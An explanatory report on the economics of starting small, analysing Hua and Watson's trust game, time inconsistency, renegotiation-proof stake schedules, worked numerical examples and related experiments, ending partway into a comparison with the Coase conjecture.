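# Can a principal commit to raising the stakes slowly?

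## The trust game and the problem of keeping to a schedule

Starting small, in economics, means opening a relationship with little at stake and raising the stakes as the other side behaves well. It suits anyone who must rely on a partner before knowing what the partner is like, from a manager with a new employee to a company deciding how much an AI system may do on its own. The manager gives the employee small tasks first, where shirking does the firm little harm, and larger ones after good work. Governments reduce arms in much the same way. The economist Joel Watson pointed out in the summary of a research grant that they begin with a few issues and add more. They rarely make one huge agreement quickly, because it would be disastrous for the country that followed through if the other cheated.

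Suppose the manager plans three months of small tasks, and the employee works hard in the first week. If he expected the full three months, the good week counts in his favour, because someone who meant to shirk had little reason to work through all those small tasks first. The manager now trusts him more, and because the large tasks earn far more, she wants to move to them early. He would welcome that whether or not he meant to shirk. But if he expected her to move early from the start, the good week is no evidence of honesty, because even an employee who meant to shirk would work hard for a week to reach the large tasks and then shirk on those.

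### The game

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, turned this situation into a game between a principal, who decides how much to entrust, and an agent, who can cooperate or betray. Time runs in periods of length Δ. At the start of each period the principal sets the stakes, α, anywhere from 0 (she entrusts nothing) to 1 (she entrusts everything). The agent sees α and makes his choice, with these results:

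| Agent's choice | Principal gets | Agent gets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | αΔ | αΔ | Another period |
| Betray | −αc | αx | The game ends |

The number c is the principal's loss from a betrayal at full stakes, and x is the agent's gain from one. All payoffs scale with α, so a betrayal at a tenth of full stakes does a tenth of the harm and brings a tenth of the gain. The payoff from cooperation accrues over time, so a shorter period yields less of it, while the gain and loss from a betrayal are the same however short the period is. The principal knows c and sees at once whether the agent has betrayed. Only the agent knows x, and the principal has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The game ends at the first betrayal for convenience, since the principal would entrust the agent with nothing afterwards anyway.

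Both players discount the future. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth δ = e^(−rΔ) times the same payoff now, where r is the discount rate and Δ is the length of a period. With r = 0.1 and Δ = 1, δ is about 0.905.

### Good types and bad types

Hold the stakes at some level α for ever and ask what the agent would do. If he always cooperates he earns αΔ now, δαΔ next period, δ²αΔ after that, and so on, which adds up to αΔ/(1−δ). If he betrays at once he earns αx. The stakes appear on both sides and cancel, so he is willing to cooperate for ever exactly when

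x ≤ Δ/(1−δ).

With r = 0.1 and periods of length 1, the cutoff is about 10.51. With periods a twelfth as long it is about 10.04, and as the periods shrink towards zero it approaches 1/r, which is 10. If the unit of time is a year, then at a discount rate of 10 per cent, cooperation that never ends is worth the same as ten years of it received today, so an agent is tempted to betray only if betrayal is worth more than ten years of full cooperation. An agent with x = 8 is therefore a good type, while one with x = 20 is a bad type.

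The labels "good" and "bad" describe an agent's incentives, which depend on patience as much as on temptation. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the cutoff rises to 20, so an agent with x = 18 changes from bad to good. A good type also has something to gain from betrayal, and he would betray now if he expected the principal to entrust him with nothing from the next period on. A bad type may behave perfectly for years, but no schedule (a planned path of stakes, conditional on good behaviour so far) can make him do so for ever. Permanent cooperation is worth at most Δ/(1−δ) times the highest stakes the schedule ever approaches. A betrayal close to that peak is worth about x times the same stakes, which is more for a bad type, so he eventually betrays.

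If the principal could choose only between zero and full stakes, she would not start a relationship when good types were too scarce. Take r = 0.1, short periods and c = 10. Going straight to full stakes earns her 10 if the agent is good and loses her 10 if he is bad, so she needs at least even odds that he is good. If only one agent in five is good, her expected result is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so she does not start. Hua and Watson proved that with intermediate levels available, as long as there are some good types, however few, there is an equilibrium in which the principal starts small, the good types go on cooperating, and the relationship has positive value.

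### Screening and its speed limit

The principal would like bad types to reveal themselves, preferably while α is low. Economists call it screening when one side sets the terms so that different types reveal themselves by behaving differently. After seeing the agent cooperate, the principal updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighting each type by how likely it was to behave as the agent just did. Suppose she is initially 40 per cent confident that the agent is good. If half of the bad types would have betrayed her this period, cooperation raises her confidence to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57 per cent. If all of them would have, it rises to 100 per cent. If none of them would have, she learns nothing from the cooperation and her confidence stays at 40 per cent.

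So the question is when a bad type would rather betray now than later, and the answer puts a limit on how fast the stakes may grow. Take the agent with x = 20, with r = 0.1 and periods of length 1. Betraying now brings him 20 times the current stakes. If he cooperates once and betrays next period, he gets 1 times the current stakes plus 0.905 × 20 times the next ones. The two come out equal when the next stakes are about 1.05 times the current ones. In general, type x is indifferent between this period and the next when

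αₖ₊₁/αₖ = (x − Δ)/(δx),

where αₖ is the level in period k. If the stakes grow faster than this, he waits. A schedule that begins at a tenth of full stakes and grows by 5 per cent a period takes about 47 periods to arrive at full stakes, which is a long time to leave most of the gains from cooperation on the table.

The mildly bad types require the stakes to rise even more slowly. For an agent with x = 12 the limit is 1.3 per cent a period, and the same climb takes about 177 periods. He has less to gain from betrayal than the agent with x = 20, so he loses less by putting it off. If the stakes stay level and he delays by one period, he loses about 1.14 (in units of current stakes) through discounting and earns 1 through cooperation, so a slight rise is enough to make waiting worthwhile. The agent with x = 20 would lose 1.90 and earn the same 1. An agent just over the line can therefore hide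 through a long, gentle climb in which agents with large x would betray early.

All of this depends on what the agent expects the principal to do next. The 47 periods have their intended effect only if the agent with x = 20 expects the principal to go through with them. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for the principal and one for each type of agent, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own plan and the principal's beliefs match how the agents act.

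### Best today, not best tomorrow

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account of this kind of problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper about economic policy. They called a policy consistent if the choice in every period is the best one at that moment, given past decisions and assuming that policymakers will make later choices in the same way. Their main finding was that the best plan overall is often inconsistent in this sense. Economists now call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out tomorrow.

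One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built. If people were sure the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them. So unless the law forbids it, they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that this problem arises even when the policymaker weighs the entire future at every step. Today's behaviour depends on what people expect of tomorrow's policy, but when tomorrow comes, that behaviour is in the past and the policymaker no longer has reason to consider it. The manager is in the same position. The small tasks planned for week two were useful in week one, because they gave a would-be shirker little to wait for. By week two the manager has already had that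 benefit, and only the drawback of the small tasks is left. The plan can fail even if the employee can't guess the exact day on which the manager will give in. As Kydland and Prescott noted about policy, partial predictability is enough. Only an agent who gave no thought to the future would believe a schedule that the principal has no reason to keep.

### Three cases of commitment

How much damage this does depends on what the principal can commit to. Contract theorists consider three cases. Salanie (2005) goes through them in *The Economics of Contracts* for a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer and does not know how much the buyer values the goods.

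Under full commitment, the principal fixes the whole plan at the start and cannot change it later, even if the agent agrees. Salanie's buyers then reveal how much they value the good by what they choose in the first period. Throughout the relationship, the seller still sells the low-value buyer less than would suit them both, because a better deal for that buyer would have led the high-value buyer to pretend to have a low value.

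Without commitment, the principal decides afresh in every period, using everything she has learned. A seller who discovers that a buyer values the goods highly raises the price until the buyer gains nothing from the trade. Buyers foresee this and hide their tastes, which economists call the ratchet effect. They reveal information very gradually, and this arrangement is the least efficient of those Salanie considers.

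In the remaining case, renegotiation, a plan stays in force unless those with the power to change it prefer another and replace it. This describes most real contracts. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observed that courts do not typically interfere when both parties agree to rescind a contract and write a new one. Both sides gain when they rewrite the contract, but everyone acts from the first day knowing that the plan can change. As a result, information comes out more slowly than under full commitment, and the relationship is worth less at the start.

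These differences are large enough that much of the theory consists of comparing the cases. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compared a series of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties could renegotiate. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, compared renegotiated long-term contracts with both short-term contracts and long-term contracts that the parties do not renegotiate.

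In the trust game, a principal who learns that the agent is probably good is tempted to give him more, whereas a seller who learns that the buyer is keen is tempted to charge him more. A bad agent therefore hides his type to win the higher stakes, while a keen buyer hides his to avoid the higher price.

There is also no contract in the trust game, so a principal who keeps to a schedule does so because of what she expects to happen otherwise. Suppose that after any departure from the schedule, even a generous one, the agent betrays at once, whatever his type, and the principal entrusts nothing from then on. Hua and Watson showed that these responses are rational for each player given the other's, and that they can hold the principal to any schedule from which, at every point, she still expects a result no worse than zero. This threat gives her close to full commitment. But it is an odd threat,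 because it means that if a manager offers the large tasks a month early, even an honest employee wrecks the project. Two people who can talk to each other would surely agree on something better. Hua and Watson therefore let the principal replace the rest of the schedule at the start of any period, within limits that the agent's incentives impose, and they call a schedule alteration-proof if she never gains by doing so.

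### Whether it can be kept, and at what price

It is not obvious that any slow schedule could pass such a test. At every point, the principal would have to prefer following the schedule to skipping ahead, but the better the screening has worked, the less reason she has to continue it. If no such schedule existed, a principal who is free to change her mind could not credibly promise to raise the stakes slowly.

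If such a schedule does exist, the principal may still lose something by settling for it, since she might have chosen a better one if she could commit. Two papers by Watson on partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other give a first indication of this loss. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) finds that only one equilibrium satisfies a strong renegotiation condition, and that the partners start small in it. Its companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), examines the most efficient equilibria without that condition. The partners generally start small there too, but good and bad types separate quickly, which they do not do in the equilibrium that withstands renegotiation. These results suggest that partners who are free to renegotiate can still start small, but that they remain unsure of each other for longer.

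## Why both sides want to jump after a good start

A schedule can expose every bad type and still be one that nobody wants to continue. Hua and Watson illustrate this with periods of length 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. The agent is good with probability 38.36 per cent. Otherwise he is bad, and his gain x from betrayal at full stakes is equally likely to be anywhere between 11.51 and 30. Hua and Watson plot the path of the stakes but do not list its values or work out what each player would gain by changing it, so the figures in the worked examples below were calculated for this report from their parameters and formulas.

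### A schedule that exposes every bad type at once

For all the bad types to betray in period 1, the stakes must rise slowly enough for the mildest of them, with x = 11.51, who is the readiest to wait. His speed limit, the growth at which he is indifferent between betraying now and next period, is a factor of

(11.51 − 1)/(11.51 × e^(−0.1)) ≈ 1.009.

That is about 0.9 per cent a period. For the stakes to reach their full level of 1 in period 30, after 29 such increases, they must start at about 0.77, so the stakes in this example cannot start very small.

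At those stakes every type behaves as the schedule requires. The mildest bad type gets the same payoff, 11.51 × 0.768 or about 8.8, whether he betrays at once or waits a period. An agent with x = 30 gets 23.0 by betraying at once and 21.8 by waiting, so he doesn't wait. A good type with x = 10 would get 7.7 by betraying and gets 8.8 by cooperating forever, so he cooperates.

The schedule can also make a relationship worth starting when it would not be worth starting at full stakes. Suppose the principal loses c = 7 if she is betrayed at full stakes. Going straight to full stakes gives her 10.51 if the agent is good and −7 if he is bad, an average of −0.28. Under the schedule, she expects about +0.06, which is tiny but positive.

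### The temptation in period 2

Suppose the agent cooperates in period 1. Every bad type would have betrayed, so the principal is now certain that he is good. If she keeps to the schedule, the stakes are 0.775 in period 2, 0.834 in period 10, 0.913 in period 20 and 1 from period 30 on. Discounted to period 2, that is worth about 8.9 to her. If she instead sets the stakes to 1 immediately and leaves them there, she gets about 10.5. She gains almost a fifth by jumping, and with no bad types left, she has no reason not to.

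Starting lower limits the damage from a betrayal, but it makes the principal much more tempted to jump once the schedule has worked. Along this path, continuing is never worth more than about 11.5 times the current stakes, because the mildest bad type is indifferent between taking 11.5 times the stakes now and cooperating for another period, and the principal earns exactly what a cooperating agent earns. If she had started at a tenth of full stakes, the climb would have taken more than 250 periods. After the first period, the rest of the schedule would have been worth about 1.2 to her, against 10.5 for the jump.

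### Why the agent does not object

One might hope that the agent would hold the principal to her plan, as a party to a contract can insist on its terms. But he has no wish to. This is what the jump does for each possible agent, counting from period 2:

| Who | Keeping the schedule | Jumping to full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, sure that the agent is good | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Good agent | 8.9 | 10.5 |
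| Bad agent, x = 11.51 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| Bad agent, x = 30 | 23.3 | 30 |

No bad agent should still be there in period 2, but if one were, he would be as pleased with the jump as the good one. Hua and Watson note that in their game, whenever the principal wants to jump ahead, all types of agent want it too. A jump raises the stakes at every date until the old schedule catches up. So whether the agent was planning to cooperate forever or to betray in a certain period, he can do the same thing on the same dates and get more for it.

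The principal therefore learns nothing from the agent's enthusiasm for an early jump, and requiring both of them to agree to any change of plan would not slow them down.

### What happens when the agent sees it coming

So far the bad types have betrayed in period 1 because they expected the principal to keep to the slow schedule for the other 29 periods. Suppose instead that they expect the principal to jump to full stakes in period 2. The mildest bad type can still get about 8.8 by betraying now. If he cooperates once, he earns 0.77 in period 1 and then betrays at full stakes, for a total of about 11.2, so he waits. The agent with x = 30 also waits, because he gets 23.0 by betraying now and 27.9 by waiting.

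Every bad type waits, however large his x, because betraying now brings 0.77x, while betraying one period later at full stakes brings 0.905x after discounting, plus whatever he earns by cooperating in the meantime. The principal would have to start at 99 per cent of full stakes to make the mildest bad type betray in period 1 when he expects full stakes in period 2, which would defeat the purpose of starting small.

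The principal therefore learns nothing from period 1, and in period 2 her confidence in the agent should still be 38.36 per cent. If she takes his cooperation as proof and jumps, she expects to get 10.5. Her true expected payoff is 4.03 − 0.616c, where c is her loss from a betrayal. That is 3.4 if c is 1 and −0.28 if c is 7.

At c = 7, the principal won't do what the agent expects, whether he expects the schedule or a jump. If he expects the schedule, his cooperation proves that he is good, so the principal jumps. If he expects the jump, his cooperation no longer proves this, and the principal would lose by jumping. Only the threat of betrayal after any departure sustains the original plan, which fails once the two players can agree to ignore that threat.

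The agent does not have to be sure of the jump to wait for it. The mildest bad type was already indifferent, so the slightest chance of a jump makes him wait. An agent with x = 20 waits if he puts the chance above about 14 per cent, and one with x = 30 if he puts it above about 20 per cent. If everyone believes there is a one-in-four chance that the principal will lose patience after a single good period, no bad type betrays in that period. A principal who intends to keep her schedule but can't convince the agent of it still loses the screening. She can't tell that this has happened, because a period in which all bad types are hiding looks the same to her as one with a good agent.

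### The stall

The principal may also be tempted to raise the stakes too slowly. A bad type who is waiting for higher stakes cooperates in the meantime. In this game his cooperation benefits her as much as a good type's, so she may prefer to keep him waiting.

Hua and Watson show this with the same parameters and a steeper path, on which the stakes grow by about 6.8 per cent a period, from about 0.15 at the start to 1 in period 30. At that rate, the worst agent, with x = 30, is indifferent between betraying now and later. All milder bad types strictly prefer to wait, so nobody betrays for 29 periods, and then every bad type betrays in period 30.

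Take c = 1. In period 30, going ahead with full stakes is worth 3.41 to the principal, the probability-weighted average of 10.51 if the agent is good and −1 if he is bad. She could instead repeat period 29's stakes of 0.94 and promise full stakes for the next period. If the bad types believe her, they cooperate once more. She earns 0.94 and faces the same prospect one period later, for a total value of 4.03. In the next period, she has the same reason to stall again.

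The temptation begins well before period 30. The principal's expected value rises to a peak of 5.74 in period 21, then declines as the mass betrayal approaches. Stalling puts her back where she was one period earlier, so from period 22 on she would rather repeat the last step than take the next one.

A bad type who expects endless stalling has no reason to delay betraying. If bad types expect the stakes to stay at 0.94 forever, even the mildest gets 10.8 by betraying and only 9.8 by always cooperating. The mass betrayal then happens in an earlier period, and the principal would want to stall before that period instead.

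Unlike the jump, the stall divides the two sides. If period 29 is repeated, the agent with x = 30 loses about 1.9, the mildest bad type about 0.16 and a good type about 0.06. Hua and Watson point out that the principal would like some stalls that no type of agent would. If a change of plan needs the agent's consent, he blocks these stalls but allows every jump. A manager who needs her employee's agreement can't keep him on trial tasks longer than she promised, but she can still promote him too soon.

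Their remaining example fails because its early stakes are lower than they need to be. They are so far below the later stakes that every type strictly prefers to cooperate. The principal can therefore earn more by raising the early stakes, without changing anyone's behaviour. A schedule that survives revision must keep some bad type indifferent between cooperating and betraying at every step as the stakes rise.

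### What a binding schedule buys

A principal who could bind herself could use plans that she will later regret. The steeper path shows roughly how much that can be worth. Suppose she skips its first 20 periods and starts at 0.55, its level in period 21, so that she reaches full stakes in her tenth period. With c = 1, this plan is worth 5.74 to her at the outset, compared with 3.41 for going straight to full stakes. But she would want to stall from the second period on, so she can use the plan only if the agent trusts her to deliver full stakes on time even though she knows that a bad agent will then betray her.

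In *Starting Small and Commitment* (journal version 2002), Watson studied two-sided partnerships and found that types separate quickly in the equilibria that are efficient given that each partner already knows his own type. Efficient here means that no other equilibrium makes one type better off without making another worse off. He also found that cooperation between good types is viable however pessimistic the partners are about each other at the start.

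Cooperation is viable without commitment too, as Hua and Watson found for a principal who can revise her schedule, but the speed of separation depends on commitment. Like the principal in period 2, partners who have just become sure of each other no longer have a reason to raise the stakes slowly, even though most of the planned increases are still ahead. The plans that are most efficient at the outset are therefore especially vulnerable to renegotiation. Partners who can't rule out renegotiation need a plan that leaves them in some doubt about each other, so that they still have a reason to raise the stakes slowly.

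### Do people jump?

These arguments assume that players calculate perfectly. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested whether ordinary people choose to start small. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin played a two-stage game. In each stage, a player could either keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Both did better if both gave, but each was tempted to keep. The stakes always totaled 10 tokens, but the split between the stages could vary. With 4 in the first stage and 6 in the second, for instance, a player could keep 4 or give 12, and then keep 6 or give 18.

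A computer picked the split at random in five sessions from an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, while the players chose it in three new sessions. Both partners entered the split they wanted, and the computer used one of the two. It showed them the split but not whose choice it was. Each session had 22 players, who changed partners after every game. They played 20 games, except in one of the new sessions, where they played 40.

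Pairs earned most when they left about 60 per cent of the stakes for the second stage, whether the computer or the players chose the split. Leaving more creates a problem similar to that of a foreseen jump. As the second stage grows, more of the uncooperative players cooperate in the first stage to reach it. First-stage cooperation is then a weaker sign of what a partner will do next, and the temptation to cheat in the second stage increases.

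The players took time to see this. In the first six games of the 20-game sessions, 61 per cent of them tended to put most of the stakes first and 36 per cent tended to start small. In the last six games, 54 per cent tended to start small and 36 per cent to start large. That final gap is not statistically significant, but the average share that players reserved for the second stage rose significantly over the 20 games, from about 46 to 56 per cent. In the 40-game session it rose from about 50 to 62 per cent.

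Over the last ten games, players who had chosen the split of the stakes themselves also earned about 10 per cent more than players given a random split, partly because the random splits were often bad. But even when the split was close to even, with 40 to 60 per cent of the stakes in the second stage, players with a chosen split earned about 19 per cent more. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible choice of stakes serves as a signal. As some evidence for this, players in the later games were more likely to cooperate in the first stage when they could infer that both they and their partner had asked for a near-even split. The 19 per cent difference may also arise because people who ask for a balanced split are more cooperative to begin with.

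These results don't show whether people keep to a slow start once it has gone well. The players fixed the split before each game and could not revise it between the stages, so they had the commitment that a principal lacks. People usually lack it in everyday life too. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, opens with a professor in a new city who has an unfamiliar dentist do a minor procedure before she agrees to major work. She can move on to the major work whenever she likes. The experiment shows that people learn to prefer a slow start when they know it will last, and that even this takes a good deal of practice.

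In a different kind of experiment, reported in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, the experimenter, Weber, set the pace. Groups played a game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns more the higher the lowest number in the group, so one cautious player can reduce everyone's earnings. If all pick 7, each gets 90 cents, and if all pick 1, each gets 30 cents. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses 30 cents. No group that began with 12 players settled on a lowest number above 1. Weber started other groups with two players and gradually added newcomers until there were 12. When the newcomers could see the group's record, several of these groups kept to higher numbers, with some success even at 7. When they could not see it, no group did better than those that had started with 12.

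Nobody in Weber's game has a hidden wish to betray the others, so it tests gradual growth more than screening. But the experimenter did commit to a pace. All players received the full timetable in writing before the first period, so no one could see two players doing well together and bring in the other ten at once. Weber's accompanying model implies that this would have been a mistake, because groups that grow more slowly should do better, as long as newcomers know the group's history.

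Hua and Watson describe one experiment that comes closer to the principal's situation. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) had people play a partnership game with no fixed end and varied which stakes were available. Players who knew very little about each other's incentives built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes gradually, and they used that option. This is some evidence that people do not always jump as soon as they can. It also fits the theory, which predicts a jump only when a good start has removed most of the doubt. If bad types are still hiding after the first few periods, a cautious player has a reason of her own to go slowly.

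## Schedules that survive renegotiation

Both schedules above fail because of when the bad types leave. If they all betray in the first period, the principal has no doubt left and raises the stakes all at once. If they all wait for the last step, she would rather not take it. In a schedule she will keep, the bad types must leave a few at a time, so that she always gains by taking the next step but takes a risk if she hurries.

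In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson found a schedule for partnerships that survives renegotiation. Each partner is either good or of a single bad type, and neither knows the other's type. The stakes follow a path in continuous time, which Watson interprets as the partners' joint choice. He requires that the partners gain nothing by holding the stakes back for a moment or by skipping a moment ahead, and only one path meets both conditions. The types separate more slowly on this path than under the binding plans described earlier. Watson also found that the stakes rise and the types separate faster when both partners are unsure of each other than when only one is. This is probably because a bad partner who waits for higher stakes risks being betrayed first.

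In that model, the path of the stakes comes from outside the game. Hua and Watson let the principal choose the stakes in every period, allow a range of bad types, and compare her schedule only with alternatives that would themselves be equilibria of the rest of the game.

### What the principal may change

An alteration, in their sense, specifies new stakes for the current period and the point in the old schedule where the principal resumes next period. In period 10, for example, she stalls if she next resumes at period 10, changes only the current stakes if she resumes at period 11, and jumps if she resumes at period 12 or later.

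The principal can't combine these alterations freely, because the old schedule makes sense only if she has the right beliefs. Suppose agents with x above 24 plan to betray in period 10 and those with x between 22 and 24 plan to betray in period 11. To resume at period 12, she needs everyone above 22 to betray now. The current stakes must be high enough that an agent with x = 23 prefers to betray now, but low enough that an agent with x = 21 prefers to wait. An alteration is feasible if such stakes exist and she sets them. In a stall, nobody should betray, so she needs stakes at which even the most tempted remaining agent prefers to wait.

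Under these rules, the principal may only rearrange what remains of her current schedule, not introduce a completely new plan. For example, she might like to announce halfway through that all the remaining bad types should wait for one last large step, but she can't because the rest of her schedule contains no such step. Hua and Watson call this internal consistency and describe it as the weakest version of the usual standards for renegotiation. If a schedule passes their test, the principal won't want to replace it with its own later parts, but she might still prefer a new plan.

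### Why she neither stalls nor jumps

Let vₖ be what the principal expects from following the schedule from period k on. If she stalls by repeating the last period's stakes, nobody betrays, she earns αₖ₋₁Δ, and she then faces the same prospect one period later. She gains nothing by this as long as vₖ is at least αₖ₋₁Δ + δvₖ, which means

vₖ ≥ αₖ₋₁ × Δ/(1−δ).

The right-hand side is the value of permanent cooperation at last period's stakes. If following the schedule is worth less than that, she stalls.

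A jump of one step brings the rest of the schedule forward by a period, and the more the rest is worth, the more she gains from having it early. In return she gives up a period of cooperation at the current stakes, and the agents who would have betrayed at those stakes betray at the next, higher ones. For the jump not to pay, the value of the schedule must not be too high:

vₖ ≤ αₖ × Δ/(1−δ) × [p − (1−p)c/xₖ].

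Here p is the chance that the agent cooperates this period, and xₖ is the marginal type, who is indifferent between betraying now and betraying next period. The bracket is never more than 1, so the schedule can't be worth more than permanent cooperation at this period's stakes.

The two schedules that failed earlier break these limits. On the steep path, the last step was worth 3.41 to the principal, below the floor of about 9.8 set by permanent cooperation at the previous period's stakes. After the quick screening, the rest of the schedule was worth 8.9 in period 2, above the ceiling of about 8.1. The limits leave a surviving schedule little room. For example, suppose periods have length 1, r = 0.1 and c = 1, the stakes were 0.47 last period and are 0.50 now, the marginal type has x = 25, and the chance of a betrayal this period is 3 per cent. Following the schedule must then be worth between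 about 4.94 and 5.09.

Hua and Watson prove that if the principal never gains by repeating a step, skipping one or changing only the current stakes, she never gains by skipping several at once, so single-step tests are enough. They also prove that in every schedule that passes these tests, the marginal type is indifferent at each step until the last bad types leave, and the stakes then rise immediately to their full level. The principal therefore never has to hold back with an agent she is sure of. The schedule in the earlier example failed because it required this in period 2.

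For a given period length, more than one schedule can survive renegotiation. There is always one that leaves the principal indifferent between moving on and stalling at every step after the first. Under others, she slightly prefers moving on.

### The limit for short periods

As the periods shrink towards zero, all alteration-proof schedules converge to a single schedule. To prove this, Hua and Watson work backwards from the betrayal of the last bad types. They construct the highest and lowest sequences of marginal types that an alteration-proof schedule could have and show that the two sequences meet.

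Let x(t) be the marginal type at time t, α(t) the stakes and v(t) the principal's expected value. Until the stakes reach their full level, the limit satisfies three equations:

α′/α = r − 1/x

v = α/r

α′/α = (1 + rc)h

Here α′ is the rate at which the stakes rise, and h is the chance per unit of time that the agent betrays. In the paper, h equals −f(x)x′/F(x), where F(x) is the probability that the type is at most x and f is the density.

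The growth rate in the first equation is the maximum for the marginal type, and it falls as the more tempted agents leave. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the stakes can grow by 6.7 per cent a year while the marginal type has x = 30, but only by 3.3 per cent once he has x = 15.

The second equation comes from the floor and the ceiling. As the periods get shorter, last period's stakes and this period's become almost equal, and so do the floor and the ceiling. In the limit, the principal's expected value always equals what permanent cooperation at the current stakes would bring.

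This explains the third equation. At a discount rate of r, a prospect worth α/r must return α per unit of time to be worth holding. Cooperation already returns α, so the growth in the relationship's value, α′/r, must exactly offset the expected loss from betrayal. If the agent betrays, the principal loses the relationship, worth α/r, plus a further cα. That gives α′/r = h(α/r + cα), which is the third equation multiplied by α/r.

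Bad types leave one after another, starting with the most tempted. The least tempted leaves at a finite time T, when the stakes reach 1.

### Where the stakes start

Hua and Watson give a formula for the starting stakes when c = 1 and the bad types' gain x is uniformly distributed between a and b. They don't give the general formula, but it follows from the third equation by a short derivation.

Let S(t) be the probability, as the principal sees it at the outset, that the agent will still be cooperating at time t. The betrayal rate h is the rate at which ln S falls, so over any stretch of time ln α rises by 1 + rc times the fall in ln S. Between the start and time T, S falls from 1 to q, the probability that the agent is good, while α rises to 1. Hence

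α(0) = q^(1+rc).

With c = 1 this becomes q^(1+r), which agrees with their solution.

The same step from any other date gives α(t) = (q/S(t))^(1+rc). By Bayes' rule, q/S(t) is the principal's confidence at time t that the agent is good, so the stakes are always her confidence raised to the power 1 + rc. The stakes equal her confidence if a betrayal costs her nothing beyond the end of the relationship, and they equal the square of her confidence if a betrayal at full stakes costs as much as permanent cooperation is worth, so that rc = 1.

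The starting stakes depend on nothing else. How tempted the bad types are affects the speed of the climb but not its first step.

### Worked cases

In this example, r = 0.1 a year, c = 1, and the bad types' gains are equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 30. The table shows two relationships, one where half of all agents are good and one where 30 per cent are.

| Share of bad types gone | Years, q = 0.5 | Confidence | Stakes | Years, q = 0.3 | Confidence | Stakes |
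|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.47 | 0 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Half | 5.2 | 67% | 0.64 | 7.8 | 46% | 0.43 |
| Three quarters | 9.1 | 80% | 0.78 | 14.5 | 63% | 0.60 |
| All | 15.2 | 100% | 1 | 27.3 | 100% | 1 |

When there are fewer good types, the stakes start lower and take much longer to rise. In both cases, the last quarter of the bad types accounts for a large part of that time, because they are the mildest and have the least to lose by waiting.

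A larger loss from betrayal has a similar effect. The earlier principal with c = 10 and only one good agent in five would not start when she could choose only zero or full stakes. With a gradual schedule, she starts at 0.2², or 4 per cent of full stakes, and the relationship is worth 0.4 to her. With the same range of bad types, she would need about 68 years to reach full stakes. Cooperation is viable, as the theory implies, but it loses most of its potential value.

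The paper is inconsistent about the effect of b, the gain of the worst type. A formal proposition states that T falls as b rises, but Hua and Watson then comment that a higher b, like a smaller share of good types, implies a lower start and a slower climb. The formula supports the proposition, because the start doesn't depend on b and more tempted agents accept faster growth before they prefer to wait. In the case with q = 0.5, raising b from 30 to 60 shortens the climb from 15.2 years to about 12.1. In this game, unlike many situations, worse agents do no more harm at the same stakes, because the principal loses c times the stakes from a betrayal whatever the agent gains.

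They suggest venture capital as an example, where an investor pays out money in stages and the entrepreneur may divert it. Their model predicts a small first investment and a long wait before a public offering in industries that are harder to judge from outside. They cite studies of staged financing by Gompers and by Tian as consistent with this. The evidence is indirect, though, because an investor who trusted the entrepreneur would also start small if she did not know whether the product would sell.

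### Why the principal keeps to it

Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes external enforcement, which relies on third parties such as courts, from self-enforcement, in which the parties follow their own incentives. The slow schedule is self-enforcing because some bad types remain until the end, so any jump makes several of them betray at once and at higher stakes.

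We can use the formulas to check the most tempting jump, the one straight to full stakes. If the principal's confidence is p, jumping is worth p/r − (1−p)c to her, because every remaining bad type betrays at once. Following the schedule is worth p^(1+rc)/r, which is more than jumping whenever p is below 1 and c is above zero, by Bernoulli's inequality. The two values are equal when p reaches 1, but by then the schedule has also reached full stakes.

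Following the schedule can be only slightly better than jumping. With q = 0.5 and c = 1, following is worth 4.67 at the start and jumping is worth 4.50. Once three quarters of the bad types are gone, the values are 7.82 and 7.80. At that point, a principal who overestimates her confidence by one percentage point, at 81 per cent instead of 80, would prefer to jump. At the start, it takes an error of about three points. With c = 10, she has a much stronger reason to keep going slowly, because following is worth 2.50 and jumping 0 at the start, and 6.40 and 6.00 at the later point.

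Because the principal is nearly indifferent to small changes at every point along the path, a modest benefit from speed that the model omits could be enough to make her abandon the slow schedule. The theorem shows that a principal can keep to such a schedule out of self-interest, but she prefers it by a comfortable margin only if betrayal would harm her greatly.

The lack of commitment also lowers her payoff. With q = 0.5, c = 1 and the same bad types, she could start the stakes at 0.62 and let them grow by 6.7 per cent a year. Every bad type would then wait and betray when the stakes became full, after 7.3 years. If she could bind herself to take that last step, this plan would be worth about 6.15 to her, compared with 4.67 for the alteration-proof schedule. With q = 0.3, the best plan of this type is worth 5.2, about twice the 2.7 she gets without commitment.

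### The comparison with the Coase conjecture

The Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase, gives a reason to expect a different result. A monopolist who sells something durable, such as a machine, would like to charge keen buyers a high price first and lower it later for the rest. But once the keen buyers have bought, she has an incentive to cut the price, and keen buyers who foresee this wait. The conjecture is that if she can change the price often enough, she cannot charge high prices at all and sets a low price from the start.

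The trust game has a similar structure. The principal can make more bad types leave by raising the stakes, just as the seller can attract more buyers by lowering the price, and in both cases the other side foresees the change. One might therefore expect the principal to go straight to high stakes when periods are very short.

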